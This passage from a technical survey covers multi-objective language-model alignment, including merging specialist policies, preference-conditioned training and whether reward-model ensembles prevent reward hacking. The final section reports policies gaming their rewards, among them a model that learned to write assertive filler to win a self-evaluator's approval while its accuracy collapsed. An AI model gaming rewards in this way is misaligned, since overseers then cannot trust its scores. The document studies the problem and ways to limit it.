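A better mixing rule would not help. Shi and colleagues construct a similar problem with two further outputs, one worth half a point on each reward and the other worth nothing on either. Swapping these two outputs' scores changes which output is the best compromise but leaves both specialists unchanged, so any method that uses only the specialists must get one version wrong.

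With a KL penalty, merging specialists can recover the compromise output. Suppose the starting model gives each of Wang and colleagues' three outputs the same probability, and β = 0.1. The specialist for reward 1 then gives the first output 92.4%, the second about 0.004% and the third 7.6%. The specialist for reward 2 swaps the probabilities of the first two outputs. Their equal-weight product gives the third output 86%, compared with 7.6% from each specialist alone.

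With a weaker penalty, the result depends on probabilities too small for training to get right. At β = 0.02, the exact product would produce the third output almost every time. But each specialist gives that output a probability of about 4 in a million, and gives the other specialist's most likely output about 2 in 10²². Training would almost never sample either one, so it could not correct errors in those probabilities.

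The theorem of Wang and colleagues turns this into a condition on coverage, which means that each specialist gives reasonable probability to whatever the other one produces. Let C now be the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two specialists give to the same response. Let p be the smallest probability that either gives to any response that matters, and suppose each specialist is within ε of the best achievable value for its own reward. With equal weights, the mixture's shortfall is then at most a constant times

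(√C + 1/p²) · ε

If one specialist gives zero probability to a response that the other produces, C is infinite and there is no guarantee. In the example with β = 0.1, C is about 22,000, so √C is only about 150, but p is about 0.00004, so 1/p² is more than 500 million. The theorem helps identify when mixing is risky, but it is little help in estimating how large the error will be.

### Training specialists on mixed rewards

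Averaging parameters can miss the best compromise even when both specialists are perfect. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate this with a model that has just two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and their average is (2, 0), where the mean of the two rewards is −3.5. The best point for equally weighted rewards is (2, −0.6), which scores −2.6. Changing the merging weights helps, but the best point on the line between the specialists scores only −2.86. The overall best point is off that line because the second reward falls four times as steeply along y as along x.

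Bone Soups therefore trains each model on a mixture of rewards. If one model learns from 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂ and the other from 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₂, they end up at about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their average is (2, −0.58), which scores −2.601, almost exactly the optimum.

The merging weights have to allow for this. With two objectives, suppose each model's main reward has weight b in training, and the user wants weight w₁ on the first objective. The first model's merging weight is then

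(w₁ − (1 − b)) / (2b − 1)

With b = 0.7 and w₁ = 0.6, the first model's merging weight is 0.75. For a user who wants only the first objective, the merging weights are 1.75 and −0.75, so the method extrapolates beyond the two models. To choose b, Xie and colleagues train with 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the usual steps and keep the value with the largest hypervolume.

In the three-output example, setting b to 0.6 or 0.7 would make the third output, the compromise, the best one for both models. Neither model would then produce the first output, which a user who puts more than 75% of the weight on reward 1 would want.

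On three pairs of objectives, with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, Xie and colleagues report these hypervolumes (higher is better):

| Objectives | Rewarded Soups | Multi-Objective Decoding | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and preference, for summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

On question answering with a much smaller model, Bone Soups also beat Rewarded Soups on all three pairs, by 0.03 to 0.07. Some of the gain may come from another step, which moves the merged model further from the starting model by a tuned amount. The evaluations used only reward models and GPT-4.

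The method also loses some of the original advantages of specialists. Training each model now requires every reward, so teams can't train in isolation, and adding an objective changes the reward mixture that each existing model should have been trained on.

Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, keep one reward per specialist but merge the specialists repeatedly during training, each time restarting all of them from the merged model. Merging after every step amounts to training on the weighted total, and merging once at the end is Rewarded Soups. On Reddit summaries, merging every 40 steps in a run of 160 scored 0.485 on average, against 0.473 for Rewarded Soups and 0.453 for training on the weighted total. Repeated merging also did best at generating molecules and DNA sequences. But the weights have to be known before training starts,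 which removes the main reason for merging.

### Mixing policies during training

PRISM, which Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, introduce, mixes predictions during training as well as afterwards. It trains one "positive" policy for each reward and a single "negative" policy that learns to imitate bad responses. All of them share one network and differ in a short learned prefix. The score for each possible next token is

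α₁ · log π₁ + … + αₖ · log πₖ − γ · log π₋

where π₋ is the negative policy and the α weights minus γ equal one. With three rewards, for instance, the weights could be 0.55, 0.25 and 0.25, with γ at 0.05.

PRISM samples training responses from the mixture and trains every policy on them, so each specialist gets feedback on compromises it might never have produced alone. To train the negative policy, PRISM converts a response's advantage on each reward to a number between 0 and 1 and takes the geometric mean. The lower the mean, the more the negative policy learns to imitate the response. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.3, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5, so a very low value on one reward lowers the mean considerably.

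Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with methods that add or multiply the rewards, including GDPO. On science questions, they report that PRISM beat the strongest of these by 17.8 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 8.0 with a Qwen model of the same size and 0.6 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Most of the 17.8-point gain came from formatting. On GPQA, the harder of the two tests, PRISM formatted 81% of answers correctly, compared with 28% for the best rival, but its accuracy was only 33.0%, compared with 30.8%.

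An arithmetic error appears to have inflated the gain of 8.0 points. The overall score is the average of format compliance, accuracy and the share of answers that satisfy both. For the smaller Qwen model on GPQA, PRISM's three figures average 47.6, but the published average is 58.5. With the corrected figure, the overall gain is 2.6 points.

On tool calling, PRISM's overall accuracy was 53.5% on the benchmark's own measure, against 52.1% for GDPO. It fell to 52.5% when each policy wrote its own training responses and to 52.8% without the negative policy, so both features seem to help a little. PRISM also scored slightly higher than its rivals on helpfulness and harmlessness across three datasets.

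PRISM takes about as long per token as a single model because its policies run in parallel, but its memory use and computation grow with the number of policies. Its specialists also train together on a shared network, so separate teams could not build them independently. Liang and colleagues did not compare PRISM with Rewarded Soups, Multi-Objective Decoding or Bone Soups, and it is unclear whether mixing during training produces better compromises than merging afterwards.

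## Preference-conditioned training: one model that takes the weights as input

Merging specialist models lets users choose the reward weights after training, but ordinary specialists are never trained on the trade-offs users then request. A preference-conditioned policy is trained with many weight vectors, so its training includes such trade-offs.

The approach is attractive because people want different things. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin et al., 2024) points out that a single reward learned from pooled comparisons tends to follow the average user. If two of three users like long answers and the third likes short ones, a policy trained on that reward gives all three a long answer. One person's needs also change from task to task. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui et al., 2024) gives the example of users who care most about usefulness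 when solving a problem and about morality when asking a controversial question. A conditioned policy can serve all these requests without retraining, so the developer trains and deploys only one model.

### Training on many weight vectors

Let π(y | x, w) be the probability of response y given both the prompt x and the weight vector w. The objective is the fixed-weight objective averaged over weight vectors drawn from some distribution:

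maximise: average over w of { expected [w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₖrₖ(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x, w) ‖ π₀) }

If one network could behave completely differently for every weight vector, maximising this average would maximise every term in it, and the network would match a separate fixed-weight policy for each vector. A real network uses many of the same parameters for all the vectors, so an update that helps with one can hurt with another.

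In Conditional Language Policy, the method of Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, each training step samples a prompt and a weight vector, and the policy writes a response given both. The response's total reward is the weighted sum of its scores from the reward models, minus a KL penalty. If this total is higher than expected, the update makes the response more likely for that prompt and weight vector.

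Suppose the tax prompt appears in training with a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness. Evasion scores 8.2 and deductions 7.1, so training favours evasion. When the prompt appears again with equal weights, evasion scores 5 and deductions 7.5, so training favours deductions. The policy can get the higher score both times only if its answer depends on the weights.

Whether a response is "better than expected" also depends on the weights. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues therefore train a value network to predict each reward separately and combine the predictions using the current weights. This is an approximation, because each prediction is an average over all the weight vectors. They also rescale each reward to a range of about 0 to 1, so that none dominates because of its range.

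The developer has to choose how often to sample each weight vector. With two rewards, uniform sampling puts at least 90% of the weight on one of them 20% of the time. The team also tried a distribution that does so about 57% of the time. This tended to make the policy more steerable but sometimes slightly reduced quality.

### Requesting a score or requesting a weight

In some methods, the user specifies target scores, such as 8 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, instead of weights. Dong and colleagues introduced a forerunner of these methods, SteerLM, in 2023. It fine-tunes a model on responses labelled with ratings for several attributes, and the user then puts the desired ratings in the prompt.

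Scores can express some requests that weights cannot, such as the same level of harmlessness on every prompt. But there may be no reply that achieves a requested combination of scores. Wang, Lin and colleagues, whose own method competes with SteerLM, give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. If nobody can write such a summary, the training data contains none, and the model's response is unpredictable. In the tax example, no reply scores 9 on both objectives, but every weight vector has a best available reply. With equal weights, it is the reply about deductions.

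Requesting a specific score can also limit response quality. A model asked for a helpfulness of 7 imitates responses rated 7, even if it could write a more helpful response that is just as harmless.

### Turning weights into target scores

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduce a method of the same name that lets users state weights but trains the model on scores. Reward models first score every response in an existing dataset. The team then standardises each reward, rounds the scores to one decimal place, adds them to the prompt, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the response. Poor responses stay in the dataset because they teach the model what a low-scoring response looks like.

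The rewards in that dataset cluster around the middle, with few examples near the Pareto front. A second stage therefore generates more of these examples by requesting the maximum on every reward but one and a random level on the remaining reward. It scores the model's responses and keeps those that reach the threshold for at least one reward, such as that reward's 70th percentile. It then fine-tunes the model again on these responses and a similarly filtered part of the original data.

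When a user supplies weights for k rewards, a formula converts them into target scores:

target i = maximum i, if wᵢ is at least 1/k

target i = minimum i + k · wᵢ · (maximum i − minimum i), otherwise

An alternative is to make each target proportional to its weight. The table compares both methods for two rewards that each range from −2 to 2.

| Weights | Proportional targets | Rewards-in-Context targets |
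|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.8 and −0.8 | 2 and 0.4 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 and −2 | 2 and −2 |

When the weights are equal, proportional targets are mediocre for both rewards, even if a better response is available. They did worse than the formula in Yang and colleagues' tests. But for equal weights the formula sets both targets to the highest score, and a response that meets both may be as impossible as the short, helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet*. The method therefore depends on the model responding sensibly to targets beyond its training data.

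Rewards-in-Context needs much less compute than Rewarded Soups or fixed-weight PPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and two rewards, training took 54 GPU hours without the second stage and 153 with two rounds of it. Rewarded Soups took 623 hours, and fixed-weight PPO took 1,477 hours for five weight vectors. Even with two rounds of the second stage, Rewards-in-Context covered the whole range of weights in about half the GPU time of a single PPO run.

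Rewards-in-Context also produced a better Pareto front than either PPO method, for both assistant replies and summaries. Its large lead on summaries may owe a lot to starting from the original Llama 2 model, whereas both PPO methods started from a version fine-tuned on preferred summaries. The original was already faithful to the posts it summarised, and fine-tuning made it less so. The test also used the same reward models as the training.

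Yang and colleagues warn that a malicious user could request harmful rewards, a problem they say affects every conditional training method. They recommend additional checks and filters.

### Fixing some scores and maximising the rest

Guo and colleagues' method, Controllable Preference Optimization, lets a user fix the score of some attributes and leave the others open. The prompt carries tags such as "Harmlessness: 5", on a scale from 1 to 5. For a tagged attribute, the goal is to get as close as possible to the requested score. For an untagged attribute, higher is always better:

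value of attribute i = −λᵢ · |score − requested score|, if the user fixes it

value of attribute i = score, otherwise

The λ weights sum to one over the fixed attributes, and a further set of weights combines the values into a total.

Training starts with ordinary fine-tuning on tagged examples and continues with DPO. In the DPO stage, the response with the higher total in each pair counts as preferred, so the label can change with the request. Suppose an evasion reply is rated 5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, while a deductions reply is rated 4 and 5. If the two attributes count equally, the total is half the helpfulness rating minus half the gap between the requested and actual harmlessness. When the user requests a harmlessness of 5, the evasion reply totals 0.5 · 5 − 0.5 · 4 = 0.5 and the deductions reply totals 0.5 · 4 = 2. When the user requests 1, the totals are 2.5 and 0,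 so the model learns to prefer the evasion reply.

The team trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on data about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. GPT-4 rated its answers from 1 to 10 on a different benchmark for each attribute. The table includes two models trained on the same data without tags, one with ordinary DPO and one with its variant Curry-DPO.

| Model and tag | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
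|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Tag: honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Tag: harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |

The tags clearly work, but the overall average of 7.69 that Guo and colleagues report for their model combines the best figure from each of the three tagged rows. No single tag reaches that average, and the best of them only equals Curry-DPO. Reaching 7.69 requires knowing in advance which attribute matters for each prompt. That is easy on a benchmark of attacks but much harder in ordinary conversation, where a harmful request may look harmless.

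### Weights that can be negative

Directional Preference Alignment, by Wang, Lin and colleagues, also puts the request in the prompt, but as a set of weights that can be negative. Negative weights are useful for verbosity, which some users want less of. Making the weights sum to one would be awkward, because 1 and −1 sum to zero, so the method represents a preference as a direction, a vector whose squared entries sum to one, such as (0.8, −0.6).

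Suppose one answer scores 80 for helpfulness and 70 for verbosity, and a shorter one scores 70 and 40. With the direction (1, 0), their totals are 80 and 70, so the longer answer ranks higher. The direction (0.8, −0.6) reverses the ranking, with totals of 22 and 32.

The method uses rejection sampling instead of PPO. For each prompt, the team draws five directions, and the current model writes 16 responses for each direction. Only the response with the highest total for its direction goes into the training set, with the direction written in the prompt. The team then fine-tunes a model on the collected responses and repeats the process. The first round needs a model that can already follow preferences stated in the prompt, so the team uses a SteerLM model to write 80 responses to each prompt, with varied target scores.

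Helpful answers tend to be longer, so the team never rewarded verbosity. It sampled preference directions (helpfulness, verbosity) evenly between (1, 0), which ignores length, and about (0.71, −0.71), which penalises length as heavily as it rewards helpfulness. Over four rounds of training, a Mistral-7B model's Pareto front for helpfulness and verbosity kept improving. Measured by the team's own reward model, this front was better than those of SteerLM and a DPO-trained version of Mistral-7B.

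With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the method still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the preferences of their reward model, which differ from GPT-4 Turbo's. They tested only one pair of objectives.

### Weights inside the parameters

A few numbers in a prompt may have little effect on a model's output. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues wrote each weight five times in a row in their prompt-based baseline to increase its effect, but further repetition did not reliably help. The alternative is to let the weights change the model's parameters directly.

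Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, do this with a kind of low-rank adapter. Panacea splits the adapter's correction to a weight matrix W₀ into simple components, each the product of one column and one row, and gives each component a strength, called a singular value. Some of the strengths are learned and stay the same for every user. The others are the user's weights:

W = W₀ + [σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_q u_q v_qᵀ] + s · [w₁a₁b₁ᵀ + … + wₖaₖbₖᵀ]

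Here u, v, a and b are learned columns, and ᵀ turns a column into a row. Raising the weight on harmlessness strengthens the harmlessness component in every adapted matrix, and a weight of zero removes it.

The factor s keeps the preference weights in proportion to the learned strengths. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the learned strengths were usually between 0.00001 and 0.01, so unscaled weights between 0 and 1 would have overwhelmed them. The right proportion differs from matrix to matrix, so training finds a separate s for each.

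Each training step draws a random weight vector, inserts it into all the matrices and updates everything else in the adapters. The loss can come from reinforcement learning, DPO or ordinary fine-tuning. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, each additional objective adds 8,192 numbers, or about 0.05% of the matrix. Zhong and colleagues trained models with up to ten objectives and proved that, under certain assumptions, the method can recover the whole Pareto front.

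Conditional Language Policy keeps a separate copy of certain layers for each reward and one copy of the rest. For a given weight vector, it averages the copies with the Rewarded Soups formula, but unlike Rewarded Soups, it trains them together. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues note that Panacea fits the same framework; its copies differ only in one simple component per matrix.

There are three versions, depending on which layers have copies:

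- The full version copies the whole model, so three rewards need three times as many parameters.
- The attention-only version copies attention layers, which determine how the model combines information from different parts of the text. In one of the team's models, the copied layers held about 20% of the parameters. Three rewards then require 0.8 + 3 · 0.2 = 1.4 times the original number.
- The final-layer version copies only the layer that turns the model's internal description of the text into next-token predictions. It needs the least memory, but the weights cannot affect anything that happens before that layer.

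In the team's tests, the full and attention-only versions were much more steerable than the final-layer version.

The method can also let users choose the strength of the KL penalty. The averaged copies are then mixed with the starting model, which gets a share of

(α − α_min) / (α · (1 − α_min))

where α is the weight on the KL penalty, 1 − α is the weight on the reward, and α_min is the smallest α used in training. The formula comes from the exact solution for a policy with a KL penalty, where it applies to the log-probabilities. If α_min is 0.01, then an α of 0.02 already gives the starting model about half of the mixture, and an α of 1 restores it completely.

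### What joint training adds

Rewarded Soups averages models that have each trained on a single reward. Conditional Language Policy trains one copy for each reward together, moving the copies in a direction that improves their weighted average. If the first reward has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, an update moves the first copy four times as far as the second, and a copy with a weight of zero does not move.

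In the two-parameter example from *Bone Soups*, the specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). Joint training that maximises the weighted reward, averaged over uniformly drawn weight vectors, instead puts the two copies at about (1, 0.27) and (3, −1.18). The table gives the weighted reward each method achieves.

| Weights | Averaging specialists | Averaging jointly trained copies | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
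| All on reward 1 | 0 | −0.53 | 0 |
| Equal | −3.50 | −2.65 | −2.60 |
| All on reward 2 | 0 | −0.13 | 0 |

Joint training comes close to the best compromise but performs slightly worse at the extremes, because each copy has to serve many weight vectors. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues found the same pattern with three rewards.

Joint training can also find responses that no specialist produces, such as the compromise in the three-output example. When a policy trains on equal weights, it gets a higher reward whenever it produces the compromise.

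### Penalising a mismatch between weights and rewards

The basic objective does not require the rewards to follow the weights closely. A policy that gives nearly the same answer for most weight vectors can still earn a high average total. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, add a penalty to discourage this. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), writes the weights in the prompt, trains with PPO and maximises

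c₁ · (weighted total) − c₂ · max(0, mismatch − φ)

The mismatch is the mean squared difference between the policy's normalised average rewards and the requested weights. The tolerance φ is 0.1 in the language experiments. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ sum to one, and the method recalculates them during training to make the combined update as small as possible. By a standard result in optimisation, such an update improves both terms unless no small step can improve both. Minimising the update exactly would require a separate gradient for every objective, so He and colleagues use an approximation based on PPO's advantages that takes less computation.

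Comparing rewards with weights requires a common scale. MOC normalises each reward as

(r − mean) / (2 · standard deviation) + 1

so an average response scores 1 on every objective. But only a weight of 1 matches that score. A weight of 0.5 corresponds to a reward one standard deviation below average, and a weight of 0.2 to one 1.6 standard deviations below. MOC therefore treats the weights partly as target scores, and the targets are low.

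This can reverse the effect of a small weight. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, both normalised rewards average 1, and c₁ and c₂ are both 0.5. The update then multiplies the advantage on the first reward by 0.5 · 0.8 − 0.5 · (1 − 0.8) = 0.3, and the advantage on the second by 0.5 · 0.2 − 0.5 · (1 − 0.2) = −0.3. If the second objective is harmlessness, the policy learns to be less harmless, although a user who gives harmlessness a weight of 0.2 presumably still wants some of it. He and colleagues argue that matching a user's preferences matters more than maximising rewards.

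An experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model measured what the penalty contributes. Kendall's tau measures how well the order of the outcomes matches the order of the weights, where 1 is a perfect match and a value around 0 means no relation.

| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted total and penalty | 10.9 | 0.96 |
| Weighted total only | 6.3 | 0.56 |
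| Penalty only | 1.9 | 0.02 |

The penalty made the policy much more steerable and widened the Pareto front. The penalty did badly on its own, which is unsurprising given the low targets.

With Llama 2 7B, MOC reached a hypervolume of 14.2 on humour and helpfulness, compared with 6.7 for Rewards-in-Context and 6.1 for Rewarded Soups. Its lead was much smaller on harmlessness and helpfulness, where it reached 10.2, compared with 9.3 for Rewards-in-Context and 8.9 for Rewarded Soups. MOC was trained on 11 weight vectors in steps of 0.1, and its outcomes stayed in the right order for vectors between those steps. With three objectives, its average tau fell to 0.66, compared with 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context.

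Reward models did all the scoring, and two sample answers give some reason for caution about what those models measure. When asked how to get close to a crocodile without it snapping, the language model recommends a really big hat if all the weight is on humour, and approaching slowly or distracting the crocodile with food if all the weight is on helpfulness.

### Memory, data and inference

The main practical differences are in what a developer has to collect, store and run.

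| Method | User's request | Training data | Storage | Extra work when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | Weights, converted to target scores | Existing responses and 20,000 generated ones, scored by reward models | One model | A few more tokens in the prompt |
| Controllable Preference Optimization | Scores for chosen attributes | Responses rated on each attribute | One model | A few more tokens in the prompt |
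| Directional Preference Alignment | A direction, with negative weights allowed | 80 generated responses per prompt in each round, scored by a reward model | One model | A few more tokens in the prompt |
| MOC | Weights | Responses generated during PPO, scored by reward models | One model | A few more tokens in the prompt |
| Panacea | Weights | Separate data or a reward model for each objective | One model and a small adapter | Setting the adapter's strengths for each weight vector |
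| Conditional Language Policy | Weights, and optionally the KL penalty | Responses generated during reinforcement learning, scored by reward models | From slightly more than one model to one per reward | Averaging the copies for each weight vector |

Joint training need not take longer than training specialists. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues trained the conditioned policy for 30,000 steps and each of two specialists for 15,000, so the totals were equal. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte GPU by using adapters and storing the model's parameters at reduced precision. But adding an objective takes more training than with Rewarded Soups, because the conditioned policy also has to train on the new trade-offs.

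Once Conditional Language Policy has averaged its copies, it generates text as fast as an ordinary model. But users who choose different weights each need a different average, which makes it harder to batch their requests. Conditional Language Policy avoids the same problem in training by drawing one weight vector per batch instead of one per example. Methods that put the user's preferences in the prompt can serve every user with the same parameters.

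## Do ensembles stop reward hacking?

Two studies from late 2023 reached different conclusions about whether ensembles stop reward hacking. Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles with a cautious combining rule nearly eliminate overoptimisation, although PPO also needs a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but cannot end it, because all the members can make the same mistake. Later evidence mostly supports Eisenstein and colleagues.

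### What different pretraining adds

The members of an ensemble usually start from the same pretrained network. To measure how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. The team then fine-tuned each network five times per task, which gave the 25 reward models mentioned earlier at each size. They built some ensembles of five from different pretraining runs and others from a single pretraining run, so that the members differed only in fine-tuning.

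The reward models for two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, learned from human comparisons. The reward models for the third task, writing news summaries that stick to the facts of the article, learned from pairs of texts labelled for whether one follows from the other.

A single reward model overrates the responses it selects. With 3-billion-parameter models, the average Reddit summary scored 0.67, and the best of 64 scored 2.88 according to the model that picked it. Other models from the same pretraining run gave those summaries 2.63, and models from different runs gave them 2.35. So about a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when the scoring model came from a different pretraining run. The loss was about a fifth for the smallest models, so using larger models did not solve the problem.

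Ensembles picked better summaries. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the summary picked as the best of 64 above one from the starting policy. Each ensemble used the mean of its members' scores.

| Reward used to pick the summary | 220 million | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
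| Ensemble, different pretraining | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

Pretraining the members separately more than doubled the benefit of an ensemble at the two larger sizes. But pretraining five networks is expensive, and the money may be better spent on a bigger reward model. One 3-billion-parameter model did as well as five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models, which have more parameters in total. On assistant replies, separate pretraining added only about one percentage point at the largest size (81.6%, against 80.5% with shared pretraining and 77.9% for single models).

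The scores began to fall under reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does. The next table gives the larger reward model's average score for assistant replies from policies trained against 220-million-parameter reward models.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Single model | Ensemble, different fine-tuning | Ensemble, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
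| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Halving the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 hurt the policy trained on a single model, but the policy trained on the most varied ensemble still improved. Halving it again hurt all three policies. With larger reward models, the most varied ensembles showed no such fall in the evaluation model's scores. However, the evaluation model was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared their errors. The team found more reward hacking when it evaluated the policies with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data.

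### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific patterns that the policies had learned in training. Only about 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data contained lists, and people had rejected these about as often as they had preferred them. After training, about half the policies' replies contained lists, both when the reward came from the ensemble and when it came from any one of three of its five members.

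Training the policy on the ensemble doubled both the length of Reddit summaries and the amount of text they copied from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries with more copying, and training turned these preferences into strong tendencies in the policy. Under the factuality reward, news summaries quickly became shorter and lost many of their numbers, which left fewer claims that could be wrong. Ensembles brought only small gains on this task, probably because every reward model favoured the same simple strategy.

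The ensembles in these tests averaged their members' scores. A more cautious rule might have helped with lists, since two of the five members pushed the policy towards them less than the others did. It would have helped less with length or missing numbers, where all the members had the same effect.

Reward models in an ensemble can share an error because the training comparisons determine their scores only for responses like those in the dataset. Suppose five reward models learn from summaries of 20 to 40 words that each extra word is worth about 0.05 points, which is roughly right in that range. All five then score an 80-word summary about two points above a 40-word one, even if readers would find the longer one tedious. The models agree because they extend the same pattern, so their agreement is not evidence that the pattern holds for longer summaries.

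Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this in a formula. Let each of J members make an error c that all of them share plus an independent error u of its own. Then

variance of the ensemble's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u)

Adding members to an ensemble reduces only the error that its members do not share, and disagreement measures only that error. Suppose an ensemble has five members, each with an error variance of 1. If half of that variance is shared, the ensemble's error variance is 0.6 and the disagreement is 0.4. If 90% is shared, the error variance rises to 0.92 and the disagreement falls to 0.08. Low disagreement can therefore make an ensemble look reliable when it has removed little of the error.

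No combining rule can get around this. If five reward models all give a reply 8 points, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 3 with a shared error of 5. The scores are the same in both cases, so the median, the minimum and the variance are too. Only evidence from outside the ensemble can separate them. (A noisy outside judge creates a further difficulty, because its noise looks exactly like an error that all the members share. Counting lists and characters, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, avoids this.)

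Afrin and Shihab also bound how far an ensemble overrates the response it picks from K candidates. If v is the variance of the ensemble's error and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the expected overstatement is at most

√(2v · log K)

apart from any constant offset in the scores for that prompt. For a single model with v = 1, this is about 2.6 at K = 32. The five-member ensemble with v = 0.6 reaches the same bound at about 320 candidates. On this account an ensemble buys roughly ten times as much search before the risk is the same, though the formula gives an upper limit and not a forecast.

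The test on real reward models was small. A 360-million-parameter language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and at least one answer was right for 37% of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score from five reward models gave a right answer for 10% of the problems. Using five reward models instead of one improved the result by 2.8 percentage points, and no other rule for combining their scores reliably beat the mean.

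*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a rate at which averaging reward models reduces reward hacking. The proof relies on a bound that applies when the averaged reward is close to the true reward on the starting model's responses. Averaging can bring the two closer only by cancelling errors that the reward models do not share.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
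|---|---|---|
| Source of the preference labels | A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, with 25% of labels flipped in some runs | People, for two of the three tasks |
| Difference between members | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning seed or pretraining seed |
| Reward model sizes | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 220 million to 3 billion |
| Judge of the policies | The same gold reward model | A larger reward model trained on the same data, and PaLM 2 |
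| Reinforcement learning steps | 3,000 in the main runs | 20,000 |

The choice of labels and judge probably explains most of the disagreement. Coste and colleagues' gold model both supplies the labels and grades the result, so if it gave lists higher scores, a policy that wrote only lists would have been graded as an improvement. Their label noise was also random, whereas a human preference for slightly longer summaries is a pattern that every ensemble member can learn.

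Training length may have contributed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for more steps, with a learning rate five times as high, until the policies had roughly converged. The models and batches differed too, so the step counts are not directly comparable.

The difference in pretraining cannot explain the result. Coste and colleagues' ensembles should have done worse, because their members shared a pretrained network, and that design was less effective in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

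The two teams' results also differ less than their conclusions do. Both found that ensembles helped in best-of-n sampling, and neither found that an ensemble alone always stops overoptimisation in PPO.

### Evaluators from different developers

If shared pretraining is the problem, one remedy is to combine models from different companies. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried this with language models as evaluators. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The reward was the probability an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the model evaluated itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with further training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write filler such as "the only logical conclusion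 is that this is the correct answer".

The team then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the Qwen model itself and fixed models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. This was a strict test, because a single low probability sharply reduces an average of logarithms. If three evaluators assign 99% and one assigns 1%, the ordinary average is about 75%, while averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 31%. The policy still found phrases that worked on most of the evaluators.

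A little outside evidence helped. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the true answer on 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This fits Afrin and Shihab's argument, but the result comes from a single task in which answers are easy to check.

More capable evaluators do not seem to make more independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

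n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

so these three are worth about 1.4. Ten weaker judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

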